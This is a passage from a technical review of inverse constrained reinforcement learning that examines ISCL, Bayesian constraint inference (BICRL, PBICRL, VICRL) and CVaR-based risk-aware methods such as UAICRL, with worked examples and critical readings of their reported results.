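The learner has demonstrations instead of the expert's policy, so it estimates the expert's cost by averaging over them. The max-min in the constraint step is harder to replace. ISCL maximises the average cost of a weighted mixture of past policies, π_mix, instead of the cost of the cheapest one:

maximise E_{π_mix}[c(τ)] over c, subject to E_D[c(τ)] ≤ ε.

With this change, the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to converge. Suppose Π holds two policies, the budget is 1, and the learner can choose between a cost function that gives them costs of 10 and 0.5 and another that gives them 4 each. Under the max-min objective, the learner would choose the second function, which puts both policies over budget. With an equal mixture, it would choose the first, because the average cost is 5.25 rather than 4. That leaves one policy within budget, so the next policy step could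 return it again. Gaurav and colleagues report that the algorithm still converged in their experiments, whereas using only the latest policy could lead to cycles.

#### The penalty method

Both steps are constrained optimisation problems of the form "minimise f(y) subject to g(y) ≤ 0". A Lagrangian solver would learn a multiplier for g, but Gaurav and colleagues found that this made the constraint step oscillate. They use a penalty method with two parts. Feasibility projection moves y against the gradient of g until g(y) ≤ 0. The solver then minimises

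f(y) + κ · ReLU(g(y)), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

and κ is a fixed weight. The penalty is zero whenever the constraint holds, so the solver gains nothing by staying far below the limit.

In the policy step, κ is 0, so only projection controls cost. If the policy's average cost exceeds ε, the solver makes actions less likely in proportion to the cost that follows them, until the average is at most ε. It then makes an ordinary PPO update based only on reward, and repeats the cycle. The PPO update can push the average cost above ε again, so the constraint holds only approximately. Gaurav and colleagues left the penalty out of this update because the penalty's gradient would interfere with learning the task.

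For the constraint step, there is no projection and κ is 15. The loss is

L(c) = −E_{π_mix}[c(τ)] + κ · ReLU(E_D[c(τ)] − ε).

While the expert is within budget, raising the cost of a state-action pair always lowers the loss. Once the expert is over budget, raising it lowers the loss only if m > κe, where m is the average number of times the pair occurs in a trajectory of the mixture and e is the average number of times it occurs in a demonstration. With κ = 1.5, the cost of a pair that the mixture visits twice as often as the expert would keep rising even after the expert went over budget. With κ = 15, the mixture would have to visit the pair more than 15 times as often as the expert for this to happen. Gaurav and colleagues tried 1.5, 15 and 150, and found 1.5 too small.

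#### Reweighting with a normalizing flow

As the policies improve, more of the mixture's trajectories look like the expert's, which creates the same conflict that Peng and Billard found in MECL. ISCL reduces this conflict by giving less weight to expert-like trajectories.

To recognise state-action pairs unlike the expert's, ISCL uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns a simple distribution such as a Gaussian into a complicated one through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the network can compute the probability density p_f(s,a) of any state-action pair. Before the main training starts, ISCL fits the flow to the expert's pairs and records the mean and standard deviation of −log p_f over them. It counts a pair as unlike the expert's if its −log p_f is more than one standard deviation above the mean.

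The weight w(τ) of a trajectory is the share of its steps that are unlike the expert's. ISCL samples past policies in proportion to the average weight of their trajectories, and then weights the cost of each sampled trajectory by w(τ). If 40 of 100 steps are unlike the expert's in one trajectory and 5 of 100 in another, the first gets 89% of their combined weight.

The weights apply to whole trajectories, so they also strongly push up the cost of the 60 expert-like steps in the first trajectory, and only the penalty term counteracts this. The threshold is also rough. If −log p_f were normally distributed, it would classify about 16% of the expert's own steps as unlike the expert. Gaurav and colleagues describe the overall improvement from reweighting as minor.

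### Results on CartPole and the robots

The experiments used 50 demonstrations per environment and five training seeds. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The Move Right (MR) version requires the cart's position x to be at least 0.2. The Mid version forbids pushing right when x ≥ 1 and pushing left when x ≤ −1. Ant and HalfCheetah are the robots from the MECL experiments, but the boundary is moved from −3 to −1, which Gaurav and colleagues consider a harder setting.

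The table gives the mean squared error between the learned and true costs over an evenly spaced set of points, with standard deviations. The last column gives the error of a network that outputs c = 0 everywhere, calculated from the true constraints and the same points.

| Environment | ISCL | MECL | GAIL-style | No constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole (MR) | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.21 ± 0.16 | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.53 |
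| CartPole (Mid) | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Ant | 0.07 ± 0.00 | 0.41 ± 0.00 | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.40 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 ± 0.00 | 0.35 ± 0.17 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.40 |

ISCL was the most accurate in every environment, including two 7-by-7 grids, where its errors were 0.08 and 0.04, compared with 0.11 and 0.21 for MECL. MECL's error on Ant is about what it would have been with no constraint. A constant cost of 0.5 would give an error of 0.25 in every row, lower than MECL's error on CartPole (Mid) and both robots.

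However, the robot task was easier than the robots' size suggests, because the constraint network received only the coordinate that the constraint depends on. It had to find a threshold for that coordinate but did not have to pick it out from 113 numbers. A sharp boundary placed 0.7 units from the true one would give an error of 0.07. A network of the same size trained directly on the true constraint had an error of 0.00, so the remaining error came from the training method, not the network's capacity.

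The comparison's assumptions also favoured ISCL. Gaurav and colleagues generated demonstrations whose average cost was within ISCL's budget, which they chose by search from 30 and 50 for CartPole and from 5 and 15 for the robots and a highway task. They ran MECL with a budget of zero and mostly its original settings, and acknowledge that it may need tuning for each environment. The results show that a hard-constraint method can fail when the expert is allowed some violations, but they are weaker evidence of which algorithm is better when both have suitable settings.

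A separate measure, the Wasserstein distance, compares where the learned policy and the expert spend their time. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution of visits into the other, so a lower distance means a closer match to the expert.

| Environment | ISCL | MECL | GAIL-style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole (MR) | 1.63 ± 0.89 | 12.32 ± 0.48 | 1.80 ± 0.24 |
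| CartPole (Mid) | 3.04 ± 1.93 | 13.21 ± 1.81 | 7.23 ± 3.88 |
| Ant | 6.84 ± 1.29 | 9.50 ± 2.84 | 8.02 ± 2.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 10.16 ± 7.49 | 7.50 ± 4.97 | 14.38 ± 2.36 |

On HalfCheetah, MECL matched the expert's visits better on average even though its constraint was seven times less accurate. The MECL policy spent less time at or behind the starting point and more time beyond position 2, which suggests it had learned to run forwards better. Gaurav and colleagues think a better solver for the policy step would close the gap. With standard deviations this large and only five seeds, the difference could also be due to chance. To save time, the robot runs used PPO-Lagrange for the policy step, so they test the penalty method only in the constraint step.

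Random environments are a main reason for wanting soft constraints, but the evidence here comes from only one of the grids. When the agent slipped in a random direction 10% of the time, the constraint error fell from 0.08 to 0.02, because the agent visited more states and gave the learner more to compare. At 50% slipping, the error was back to 0.08. The distance between the learned and expert visits rose throughout, from 0.36 without slipping to 1.29.

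### The effect of the budget

Fixing the budget in advance is harmless only if costs can take any size, but ISCL's network ends in a sigmoid, which limits the cost of each step to at most 1. If the true budget is 15 and the learner uses 5, it can divide every cost by three and allow exactly the same policies. But a learner that uses 15 when the true budget is 5 would have to triple every cost, which is impossible for any step whose cost is already 1.

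Suppose the expert avoids a single forbidden cell on a grid and the learner's budget is 5.99. A path through that cell goes over budget only if at least six of its steps are costly, so the learner has to put costs on at least five harmless steps. Gaurav and colleagues tested budgets of 0.99, 2.99 and 5.99 on the two grids. With larger budgets, the errors were larger and the learner put high costs on more cells.

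They chose a budget of 0.99 for the grids to rule out any cell with a cost of 1. This excludes a policy that always enters such a cell, but a policy that enters one once on 99% of its trajectories has an average cost of exactly 0.99 and is still within budget.

Discounting makes later costs count for less, so it also matters when the costs occur. HalfCheetah had a budget of 15, a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps. A robot that breaks the constraint at every step from the start uses up this budget in about 16 steps, but one that obeys it for the first 189 steps could break it on all of the remaining 811 and stay within budget.

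In its ideal form, the multi-task method in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* requires the policy's cost to be no higher than the expert's under every candidate cost function. The expert's cost therefore serves as the threshold, and the user doesn't have to choose one. In the practical version, the user sets the threshold.

### Soft constraints as learned penalties

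*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "soft constraint" differently. Its method, MESC-IRL, learns a penalty for each kind of violation and subtracts it from the nominal reward, so the agent breaks a rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. If the penalty for speeding is 5, a driver who would gain 3 by speeding keeps to the limit, but a driver who would gain 8 in an emergency breaks it. These penalties stay fixed, whereas methods with a budget fix the average amount of violation and adjust the penalty through λ.

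The penalty is a weighted sum of features of each step, such as the cell, the direction of movement and the colour of the floor. MESC-IRL adjusts the weights much as Baert and colleagues adjust their multipliers, by comparing the policy's features with the expert's. It can then convert the penalty q into a probability that the step is forbidden,

sigmoid((q − σ)/σ),

where σ combines the standard deviations of the nominal and learned rewards. A penalty equal to σ gives a probability of 0.5. Even a step with no penalty gets 0.27, so these figures are better for ranking steps than as literal probabilities.

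In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) tested the method on 9-by-9 grids where 10% of actions failed and the agent moved at random instead. They report that with 100 demonstrations, it almost never found constraints that did not exist and rarely underestimated real ones. But the penalty was 50 for each violation and 4 for an ordinary move, so breaking a rule was worthwhile only if it saved more than 12 moves. On a grid of this size, such constraints are close to hard ones, so the experiments provide little evidence about milder penalties.

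Learned penalties can carry over to new layouts. In 50 trials, Glazier and colleagues moved the goal, the coloured cells and the forbidden cells, then gave the learner 50 new demonstrations. Starting from the old penalties led to faster learning and higher reward than starting from nothing. The method needs a finite list of states, and they left continuous actions to future work.

*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) applies penalties to noisy demonstrations that may violate the constraints. It estimates one set of penalty weights for all demonstrations, choosing those that bring the demonstrations closest to satisfying the optimality conditions. This leaves fewer unknowns to estimate than using separate multipliers for each demonstration.

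### Recent work and multiple constraints

Some recent methods keep hard constraints. Zhang and colleagues require the constraint to hold at every step with probability 1, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions budgets but defines constraints as a set of forbidden states. *ILCL*, however, combines its temporal-logic formulas with a budget on expected cumulative cost.

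ISCL learns only one constraint. If there were several, or if the reward were also unknown, many combinations of costs and rewards would explain the same demonstrations. Gaurav and colleagues say the learner would then need a way to prefer one combination over another.

*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) deals with several costs, each with its own limit, without estimating them. A policy's expected cost is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of how often it visits each pair multiplied by that pair's cost. If the agent visits every pair as often as the expert does, it has the same expected cost as the expert under every cost function, so it meets every limit that the expert meets. However, matching the expert's visits gives the agent no separate cost function to use when the task or the robot changes. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations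 in settings with unknown constraints* also aims to learn a policy directly, and combines expected reward and an assessment of safety in a single Q-value for each state and action.

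## Posterior distributions over constraints

MECL and ISCL each return a single constraint network. Often several constraints explain the demonstrations almost equally well, and the one that comes out can depend on the size of a penalty or on the random seed. A Bayesian learner instead keeps a probability for every candidate constraint. It starts from a prior P(φ), which describes its beliefs before it sees any demonstrations D, and multiplies the prior by the likelihood to get the posterior:

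P(φ|D) ∝ P(D|φ) P(φ).

### What a single estimate leaves out

The example with trajectories A, B and C already contains a prior. Subtracting 0.5 from the log-likelihood for each ban multiplies the likelihood by e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61, which is equivalent to giving A and C each a 38% prior probability of being forbidden. The table gives the posterior after the expert demonstrates B once and after ten independent demonstrations.

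| Banned | Prior | After one demonstration | After ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.39 | 0.20 | under 0.001 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.13 | under 0.001 |
| A | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| A and C | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

After one demonstration, the best single answer is that only A is forbidden, with a probability of just 36%. This answer treats C as allowed, although the two rows in which C is forbidden have a total probability of 44%. The posterior also depends on the number of demonstrations, which Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule does not take into account. With ten demonstrations, the probability that C is forbidden rises to 93%.

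Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, propose using a posterior for robust policies and active learning. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same two reasons for learning a posterior over rewards. Here, a robust policy would avoid C because the probability that it is forbidden is 44%. In active learning, the learner requests the demonstrations it expects to be most informative. If the expert repeats the original task and takes B again, the probability that C is forbidden rises only to 52%. If the designer first raises C's reward to 3, making C the best trajectory, and the expert still takes B, the probability rises to 85%.

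### Sampling constraint sets

Papadimitriou and colleagues call their algorithm Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL). In the form that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, φ labels each state in a finite list as allowed or forbidden, and the learner also infers a penalty λ for entering forbidden states. The prior is uninformative, so it doesn't favour small constraint sets. BICRL can report either the most probable set or the average over the posterior. In the toy example, a flat prior makes "A and C" the most probable set, at 45%, and choosing it repeats the old tendency to forbid everything undemonstrated. The average keeps more of the uncertainty, with a 77% chance that A is forbidden and a 57% chance that C is.

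The likelihood comes from the causal-entropy policy that Baert and colleagues also use. Up to a factor for the environment's own randomness, it is

P(D|φ,λ) ∝ Πₜ exp(Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)),

where Q and V are the long-run values of actions and states under the candidate constraints and penalty. The formula scores each action given its state, so the learner can use partial trajectories or even isolated state-action pairs. A finite λ also lets the learner tolerate an expert's mistake, because a violation then becomes unlikely but not impossible. (Liu and colleagues write the penalty as λ log φ, which is infinite at a forbidden state for any positive λ, so λ would have no effect there.)

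A 9-by-9 grid has 2⁸¹ possible sets of labels, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is far too many to score one by one. BICRL uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which wanders through the sets and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. A sampler of this kind works as follows:

1. Start with a random set of labels and a random penalty.
2. Propose a small change, such as flipping one label or adding Gaussian noise to the penalty.
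3. Solve the planning problem for the proposal to get Q and V, and compute its likelihood.
4. Accept the proposal if its posterior probability is higher. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of new to old.
5. Record the current set and return to step 2.

In the toy example, the sampler would accept a move from "A" to "A and C" 83% of the time and would always accept the move back. The constant that normalises the posterior cancels in the acceptance ratio, so the sampler doesn't need it.

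Liu and colleagues describe the posterior from each run as the prior for the next. This is correct if each run uses new demonstrations. Reusing the same ones would count the same evidence repeatedly, so ten runs on a single demonstration of B would give the 93% that should require ten demonstrations.

Step 3 limits the method to small problems. On a grid, dynamic programming solves the planning problem quickly, and the solution for the last proposal is a good starting point for the next. For a robot, the learner would have to train a policy by trial and error for each proposal. If that took an hour, 10,000 samples would take more than a year. Stopping training early would save time but give the wrong likelihood, and therefore the wrong acceptance probability.

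Papadimitriou and colleagues also propose a hierarchical version, which infers constraints separately in parts of the state space and then combines them. They report that it is accurate and efficient. The hierarchical version makes each planning problem smaller but still needs a finite list of states, which a continuous space doesn't have. Liu and colleagues say that BICRL was validated mainly in discrete state spaces and that extending it to continuous ones is an open problem.

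### Inference from ranked demonstrations

Planning is necessary only because the likelihood compares the demonstrations with everything else the expert could have done. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) compares the demonstrations only with each other. A person sorts them into groups from best to worst, and the algorithm, PBICRL, searches for penalties that explain the ranking.

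For a trajectory τᵢ from a better group than τⱼ, let g be the difference in their average rewards per step after subtracting the penalties. The likelihood that the person prefers τᵢ is

P(τᵢ ≻ τⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(m − βg)).

With the margin m at zero, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices. Its log-likelihood rises little when a large gap grows larger. With β = 1, increasing g from 3 to 6 raises the log-likelihood by only 0.05, so the model can badly underestimate the penalty for a very serious violation. With m = 3, the same increase in g raises the log-likelihood by 0.64.

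PBICRL gives each candidate feature an on/off label and a weight. Each proposal flips a label or adds Gaussian noise to a weight. The learner can then rescore the demonstrations by adding up rewards, without training a policy. A feature whose label is off has a penalty of exactly zero, which helps rule out irrelevant features.

Papadimitriou and Brown first tested PBICRL on a point moving across a plane, with penalties of 10 and 100 for entering two forbidden regions. They supplied three groups of 60 demonstrations. PBICRL found both regions, while an earlier Bayesian method without the on/off labels also gave weight to features that should have had none. Without margins, PBICRL inferred too small a penalty for the worse region. The expert then stated that the gap between the second and third groups was about four times the gap between the first and second. Papadimitriou and Brown repeated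 the inference with several sets of margins and kept the one that came closest to this ratio. The inferred penalties improved considerably, but only with this additional feedback.

They also tested PBICRL on HalfCheetah and Ant, which now had to stay behind a boundary. PBICRL had to find the boundary's position as well as the penalty. The table compares PBICRL with ISCL over five seeds.

| Robot | True boundary | Squared error, ISCL | Squared error, PBICRL | Time, ISCL | Time, PBICRL |
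| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 69.74 ± 0.40 | 0.073 ± 0.12 | 20,650 s | 3,298 s |
| Ant | 10 | 103.37 ± 0.21 | 0.20 ± 0.29 | 22,703 s | 3,165 s |

A squared error of 69.74 means ISCL's boundary was about 8.4 units from the true one, so it was close to the robot's starting point. PBICRL's was about 0.3 units away. Papadimitriou and Brown claim an order-of-magnitude speed advantage, but these times differ by factors of 6.3 and 7.2.

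The two methods also had different data. ISCL received 200 good demonstrations, some of which broke the constraint, while PBICRL received 100 good and 100 bad ones with labels. Trajectories on both sides of a boundary make it much easier to find, but a person or robot has to break the constraint to produce the ones on the far side, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

PBICRL returns only the most probable constraint, so these experiments don't test the quality of its uncertainty estimates. The spread of its samples would probably be too small, because the likelihood treats all comparisons as independent. In the point-mass test, 180 demonstrations in three groups of 60 produce 3 × 60 × 60 = 10,800 comparisons, but these all come from sorting the demonstrations once, and each demonstration appears in 120 of them.

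### VICRL: a Beta distribution at each step

VICRL, from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022), trains a network that outputs two positive numbers, u and v, for each state and action. These define a Beta distribution over φ(s,a), with density proportional to φ^(u−1) (1−φ)^(v−1) between 0 and 1. The network keeps u and v positive by passing its raw outputs x through log(1 + eˣ). This method avoids both listing the states and sampling whole constraint sets.

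The mean is u/(u+v), and the variance is uv/((u+v)²(u+v+1)). The ratio of u to v sets the mean, and for a given ratio, a larger u+v makes the distribution narrower. The two distributions below have the same mean but very different shapes.

| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that φ < 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2% |
| Beta(0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.21 | 7.7% |

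Draws from Beta(9, 1) mostly fall between 0.7 and 1. Beta(0.9, 0.1) puts most of its probability close to 1 and most of the rest close to 0. If the true constraint is hard, φ is either 0 or 1, so Beta(0.9, 0.1) better describes a step with a 90% chance of being allowed.

#### The evidence lower bound

The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so VICRL looks for the distribution q(φ) closest to it among those the network can produce. It maximises the evidence lower bound,

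E_q[log P(D|φ)] − KL(q(φ) ‖ P(φ)).

The difference between log P(D) and this bound is the KL divergence from q to the true posterior. Since log P(D) doesn't depend on q, raising the bound brings q closer to the posterior. The bound's first term rewards constraints that explain the demonstrations, and the second penalises departures from the prior.

The first term uses the same maximum-entropy likelihood as MECL. Each draw of φ has its own normalising constant Z and its own best policy, so computing the likelihood exactly would require solving a planning problem for every draw, as the sampler does. VICRL instead alternates between training a single policy and training the constraint network, as MECL does.

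If the prior at each step is Beta(u₀, v₀), the KL divergence for that step is

log[Γ(u+v) / (Γ(u)Γ(v))] − log[Γ(u₀+v₀) / (Γ(u₀)Γ(v₀))] + (u−u₀)(ψ(u) − ψ(u+v)) + (v−v₀)(ψ(v) − ψ(u+v)).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm. VICRL sums this expression over the state-action pairs in the data, which makes it easy to compute on small batches.

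The KL term replaces MECL's regulariser, and Liu, Luo and colleagues point out that it controls the variance as well as the mean. With a prior of Beta(9, 1), for example, the penalty is 21.7 for Beta(1, 9), under which the step is almost certainly forbidden. The penalty is 5.8 for Beta(0.9, 0.1), which has the same mean as the prior but a higher variance. A penalty on the average of 1 − φ would be the same for Beta(0.9, 0.1) and the prior.

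### What the spread measures

Liu, Luo and colleagues intend the distribution to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. Its spread should then shrink as demonstrations accumulate and be larger far from them. Their main experiments measure rewards and violations rather than the spread, but the objective gives reasons to doubt that the spread behaves in either way.

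When the expert takes a step n times and the current policy never takes it, the step contributes n E_q[log φ] to the likelihood. If the learner subtracts the KL divergence once, the best distribution is Beta(u₀ + n, v₀). With a Beta(9, 1) prior, 100 demonstrations give Beta(109, 1), which has a standard deviation of 0.009. But a sum over the data subtracts the KL divergence at every occurrence, so n multiplies both terms and does not affect the best distribution. With the same prior, that distribution is Beta(10, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.083, whether the expert takes the step once or 100 times.

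Likewise, copying every demonstration ten times multiplies both terms of the objective, the likelihood and the KL sum, by ten, so the best network stays the same. A true posterior would become narrower, as in the toy example. The spread therefore depends on the strength of the prior and on how the expert's visits compare with the policy's, but not on the amount of data.

An exact posterior that treats steps separately would return to the prior away from the data. VICRL's sum contains no term for steps outside the data, so nothing keeps the network close to the prior there, and its output depends on how it extrapolates. A network built from ReLU units extrapolates linearly far from its training data. Suppose v stays at 1 while u rises from 9 at the edge of the data to 59 some distance away. The standard deviation then falls from 0.09 to 0.016, so the network becomes more confident where it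 has no evidence. With other weights, the standard deviation could grow instead. One way to pull the network back towards the prior would be to apply the KL term to random states and actions as well.

### Treating steps as independent

VICRL also gives each state-action pair a separate distribution, so it can't represent how constraints at different steps depend on each other. Suppose the expert avoids a shortcut with two steps that might be forbidden, x and y, and the evidence shows that at least one of them is. If "only x", "only y" and "both" are equally likely, each step has a two-thirds chance of being forbidden. Independent draws with these probabilities would allow both steps one time in nine, although the evidence rules that out.

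A learner unsure whether a speed limit is 30 or 40 m/s should consider two rules, each applied throughout a trajectory. If it draws the limit independently at each step, it can forbid 34 m/s and allow 36 m/s in the same trajectory, which is inconsistent with either limit.

Independence also averages out most of the uncertainty over long trajectories. If each of 1,000 steps has the distribution Beta(0.9, 0.1), the total undiscounted cost has a mean of 100 and, with independent draws, a standard deviation of 6.7. If all the steps shared a single draw, the standard deviation would be 212. With Beta(9, 1) and independent draws, it is 2.9, so the more uncertain network looks much like the more certain one over a whole trajectory.

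The policy step uses the spread even less. PPO-Lagrange constrains expected cost, and the expected value of 1 − φ depends only on the mean of the Beta distribution. Liu, Luo and colleagues also define a trajectory cost of 1 − Πₜ φ(sₜ,aₜ), but the expected product of independent draws is the product of their means. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(0.9, 0.1), which both have mean 0.9, therefore impose the same constraint on the policy, apart from sampling noise.

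VICRL violated constraints less often than MECL on most of the benchmark's tasks. Liu, Luo and colleagues attribute this to the policy having to satisfy all the sampled constraints, which they say makes it conservative. That explanation is less convincing because sampling alone doesn't make a policy conservative under an expected-cost constraint. The KL term also changes the means and may account for more of the improvement. A policy could use the spread of φ directly by acting on a low quantile instead of the mean, as later confidence-aware methods do.

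### Uncertainty about the whole network

Another approach keeps a distribution over the network's weights. Each draw then gives a complete constraint function, so nearby states can be forbidden or allowed together. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a method by Xu and Liu (2024) that approximates this with dropout, which switches off random units in the network. Each pattern of missing units acts as a slightly different network.

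The method measures how much these networks disagree by taking the entropy of their average prediction and subtracting the average of their individual entropies. If one network gives a trajectory a 0.99 probability of being feasible and another gives it 0.01, the result is 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69 for a yes-or-no prediction. If both give it 0.5, the result is zero, because their predictions are the same even though each is uncertain. A single Beta distribution at each step doesn't allow this comparison between complete explanations.

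Xu and Liu then reduce the disagreement by adding generated trajectories, labelled feasible or infeasible, to the training data. This can make predictions more consistent in places the demonstrations don't cover. But the generated labels add no new observations of the expert, so the networks may converge on the same wrong prediction.

Reward learning involves a similar trade-off between scale and uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work that gave up crucial parts of the uncertainty estimate to handle larger problems, and presents its own method as a step towards full posteriors in higher dimensions.

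## Chance constraints, risk measures and confidence levels

The claim that a robot is "90% safe" can mean three things. The robot may stay within its limit on 90% of trajectories. The average cost of its worst 10% of trajectories may be within the limit. Or its designers may be 90% sure that the constraint they inferred is at least as strict as the real one. The first two meanings concern randomness in the policy and the environment (aleatoric uncertainty), and the third concerns doubt about the constraint (epistemic uncertainty). More demonstrations can reduce that doubt but can't remove the randomness.

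Suppose a learner infers the opening example's energy limit. It estimates 2.5 units, with 70% confidence that the real limit is no lower, and its policy stays within 2.5 units on 95% of trajectories. If the real limit is at least 2.5, the policy breaks it at most 5% of the time. If the real limit is lower, the policy might break it every time. The overall probability of a violation is therefore at most 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 = 33.5%. But this bound applies to the average over many attempts at learning the limit, and the violation rate after any one attempt could be close to zero or close to 100%.

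### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that all but the worst share α of trajectories stay within:

VaR_α = the smallest v such that P(c(τ) ≤ v) ≥ 1 − α.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of that worst share. It also has a form that is easier to optimise,

CVaR_α = min over η of η + E[max(0, c(τ) − η)] / α,

where the best η is VaR_α. Papers label the levels in opposite ways. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses the size of the tail, as here, while *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses 1 − α. "CVaR at 0.95" can therefore mean the worst 95% of outcomes or the worst 5%.

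In the energy example, the policy uses 2 units on 80% of trajectories and 6 units on the other 20%. The worst 25% of trajectories therefore include the 20% that use 6 units and another 5% that use 2 units, so CVaR_0.25 = (0.20 × 6 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.25 = 5.2. The table compares this policy with the one that uses 2 units on 95% of trajectories and 30 units on the rest.

| Tail share α | VaR, 2 or 6 units | CVaR, 2 or 6 units | VaR, 2 or 30 units | CVaR, 2 or 30 units |
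| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 2 | 2.84 | 2 | 3.47 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 5.2 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 16 |

A limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, since VaR_0.1 ≤ 3 means that at least 90% of trajectories use 3 units or less. The second policy satisfies this constraint, although its worst trajectories use ten times the limit. CVaR accounts for the size of the excess. It is never lower than VaR or the mean, so a policy that satisfies a CVaR limit also satisfies the chance constraint and the soft constraint with the same budget.

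With a budget near zero, however, CVaR adds little. The worst trajectories can't contribute more than the whole of the average cost, so

E[c(τ)] ≤ CVaR_α ≤ E[c(τ)] / α.

If the budget is exactly zero, limiting the mean and limiting CVaR both forbid any cost at all.

### A policy step that accounts for bad outcomes

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add CVaR to the policy step. They argue that human experts tend to avoid risk, so a policy that only controls its average cost can't reproduce the experts' behaviour. For example, a driver on a windy day may stay a metre away from a cliff edge. A learner that doesn't account for the driver's caution might infer that the last metre of road is forbidden.

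Their algorithm, UAICRL, replaces the average-cost constraint with CVaR_α[c(τ)] ≤ ε. Its cost network predicts 64 quantiles of the future cost Z(s) instead of the average, and learns them from the distributional Bellman equation,

Z(s) = c(s,A) + γZ(S′),

which states that both sides have the same probability distribution. A is the random action and S′ the random next state. Training adjusts the quantiles at s to match the observed cost of a step plus the discounted quantiles at the state that follows. CVaR is then an average over the highest quantiles.

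The published algorithm only partly implements the CVaR constraint. Its policy update scores a step by c + γCVaR[Z(s′)] − CVaR[Z(s)], which averages over the possible next states. Suppose one action always costs 2.9, and another costs 2 or 6 depending on the next state, with the energy example's probabilities. With α = 0.25, the CVaRs are 2.9 and 5.2, but the update compares 2.9 with the mean of 2.8 and favours the second action despite its higher CVaR. The update does respond to risk that remains after the next state, such as many more steps of noise close to a boundary. The multiplier λ responds to the average cost of a step, not to CVaR. The budget is 10⁻⁸, so the risk measure matters mainly through the actions that the update reinforces.

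UAICRL handles epistemic uncertainty separately, in the constraint step, using the dropout networks and generated trajectories that the survey by Liu and colleagues describes. Two generators produce the trajectories, one trained on the demonstrations and the other on the policy's data. Each generator assigns a "flow" to every action and samples actions in proportion to their flow. Training makes the flow into each state match the flow out. UAICRL labels trajectories from the demonstration generator feasible and those from the policy generator infeasible. This mislabels the policy's harmless steps, a problem PUCL is designed to avoid.

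The measure of disagreement between the dropout networks contains two entropies. Xu and Liu treat the entropy of the average prediction as independent of the network's weights and drop it from the objective. The remaining term rewards each network for predicting a φ close to 0.5, which can prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar trajectories but doesn't directly make the networks agree.

### Results of the uncertainty-aware method

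Xu and Liu first tested UAICRL on three 7-by-7 grids where the environment replaced 1% of actions with random ones. UAICRL broke the constraint on 13%, 9% and 34% of trajectories, while the lowest rates among the four baselines (the classifier, the GAIL-style method, MECL and VICRL) were 33%, 19% and 45%. On a ten-step path, fewer than 10% of trajectories would contain a random action, so most of the baselines' violations must come from the learned constraint or the policy, not the random actions.

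In the robot tests, each transition included Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives averages over four seeds. Feasible reward is the reward collected before the first violation.

| Robot | Tail share α | Violation rate, lowest baseline | Violation rate, UAICRL | Feasible reward, highest baseline | Feasible reward, UAICRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 615 | 1,714 |
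| Ant | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 965 | 1,314 |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 222 | 400 |
| Swimmer | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 106 | 177 |
| Pendulum | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

UAICRL earned the most reward on every robot, but it clearly reduced violations only on HalfCheetah and the pendulum, the only two robots with a tail share of 0.25. Ant, Walker and Swimmer used a share of 0.95, which under Xu and Liu's definition gives almost the plain mean (2.84 against 2.8 in the energy example), so their policies were barely risk-averse. Their higher rewards probably come from another part of the method, such as the generated trajectories. The Ant result is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 533 on a reward of 1,314.

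Another test gave each agent the true constraint, so any difference in results came from the policy step. Using CVaR in place of the mean reduced violations in most cases, but sometimes made the robot too cautious to earn much reward. Some of UAICRL's advantage would therefore remain even if the constraint were known. On a simulated highway with a speed limit, UAICRL earned the most reward with a low violation rate, while the GAIL-style method broke the limit least often but earned little.

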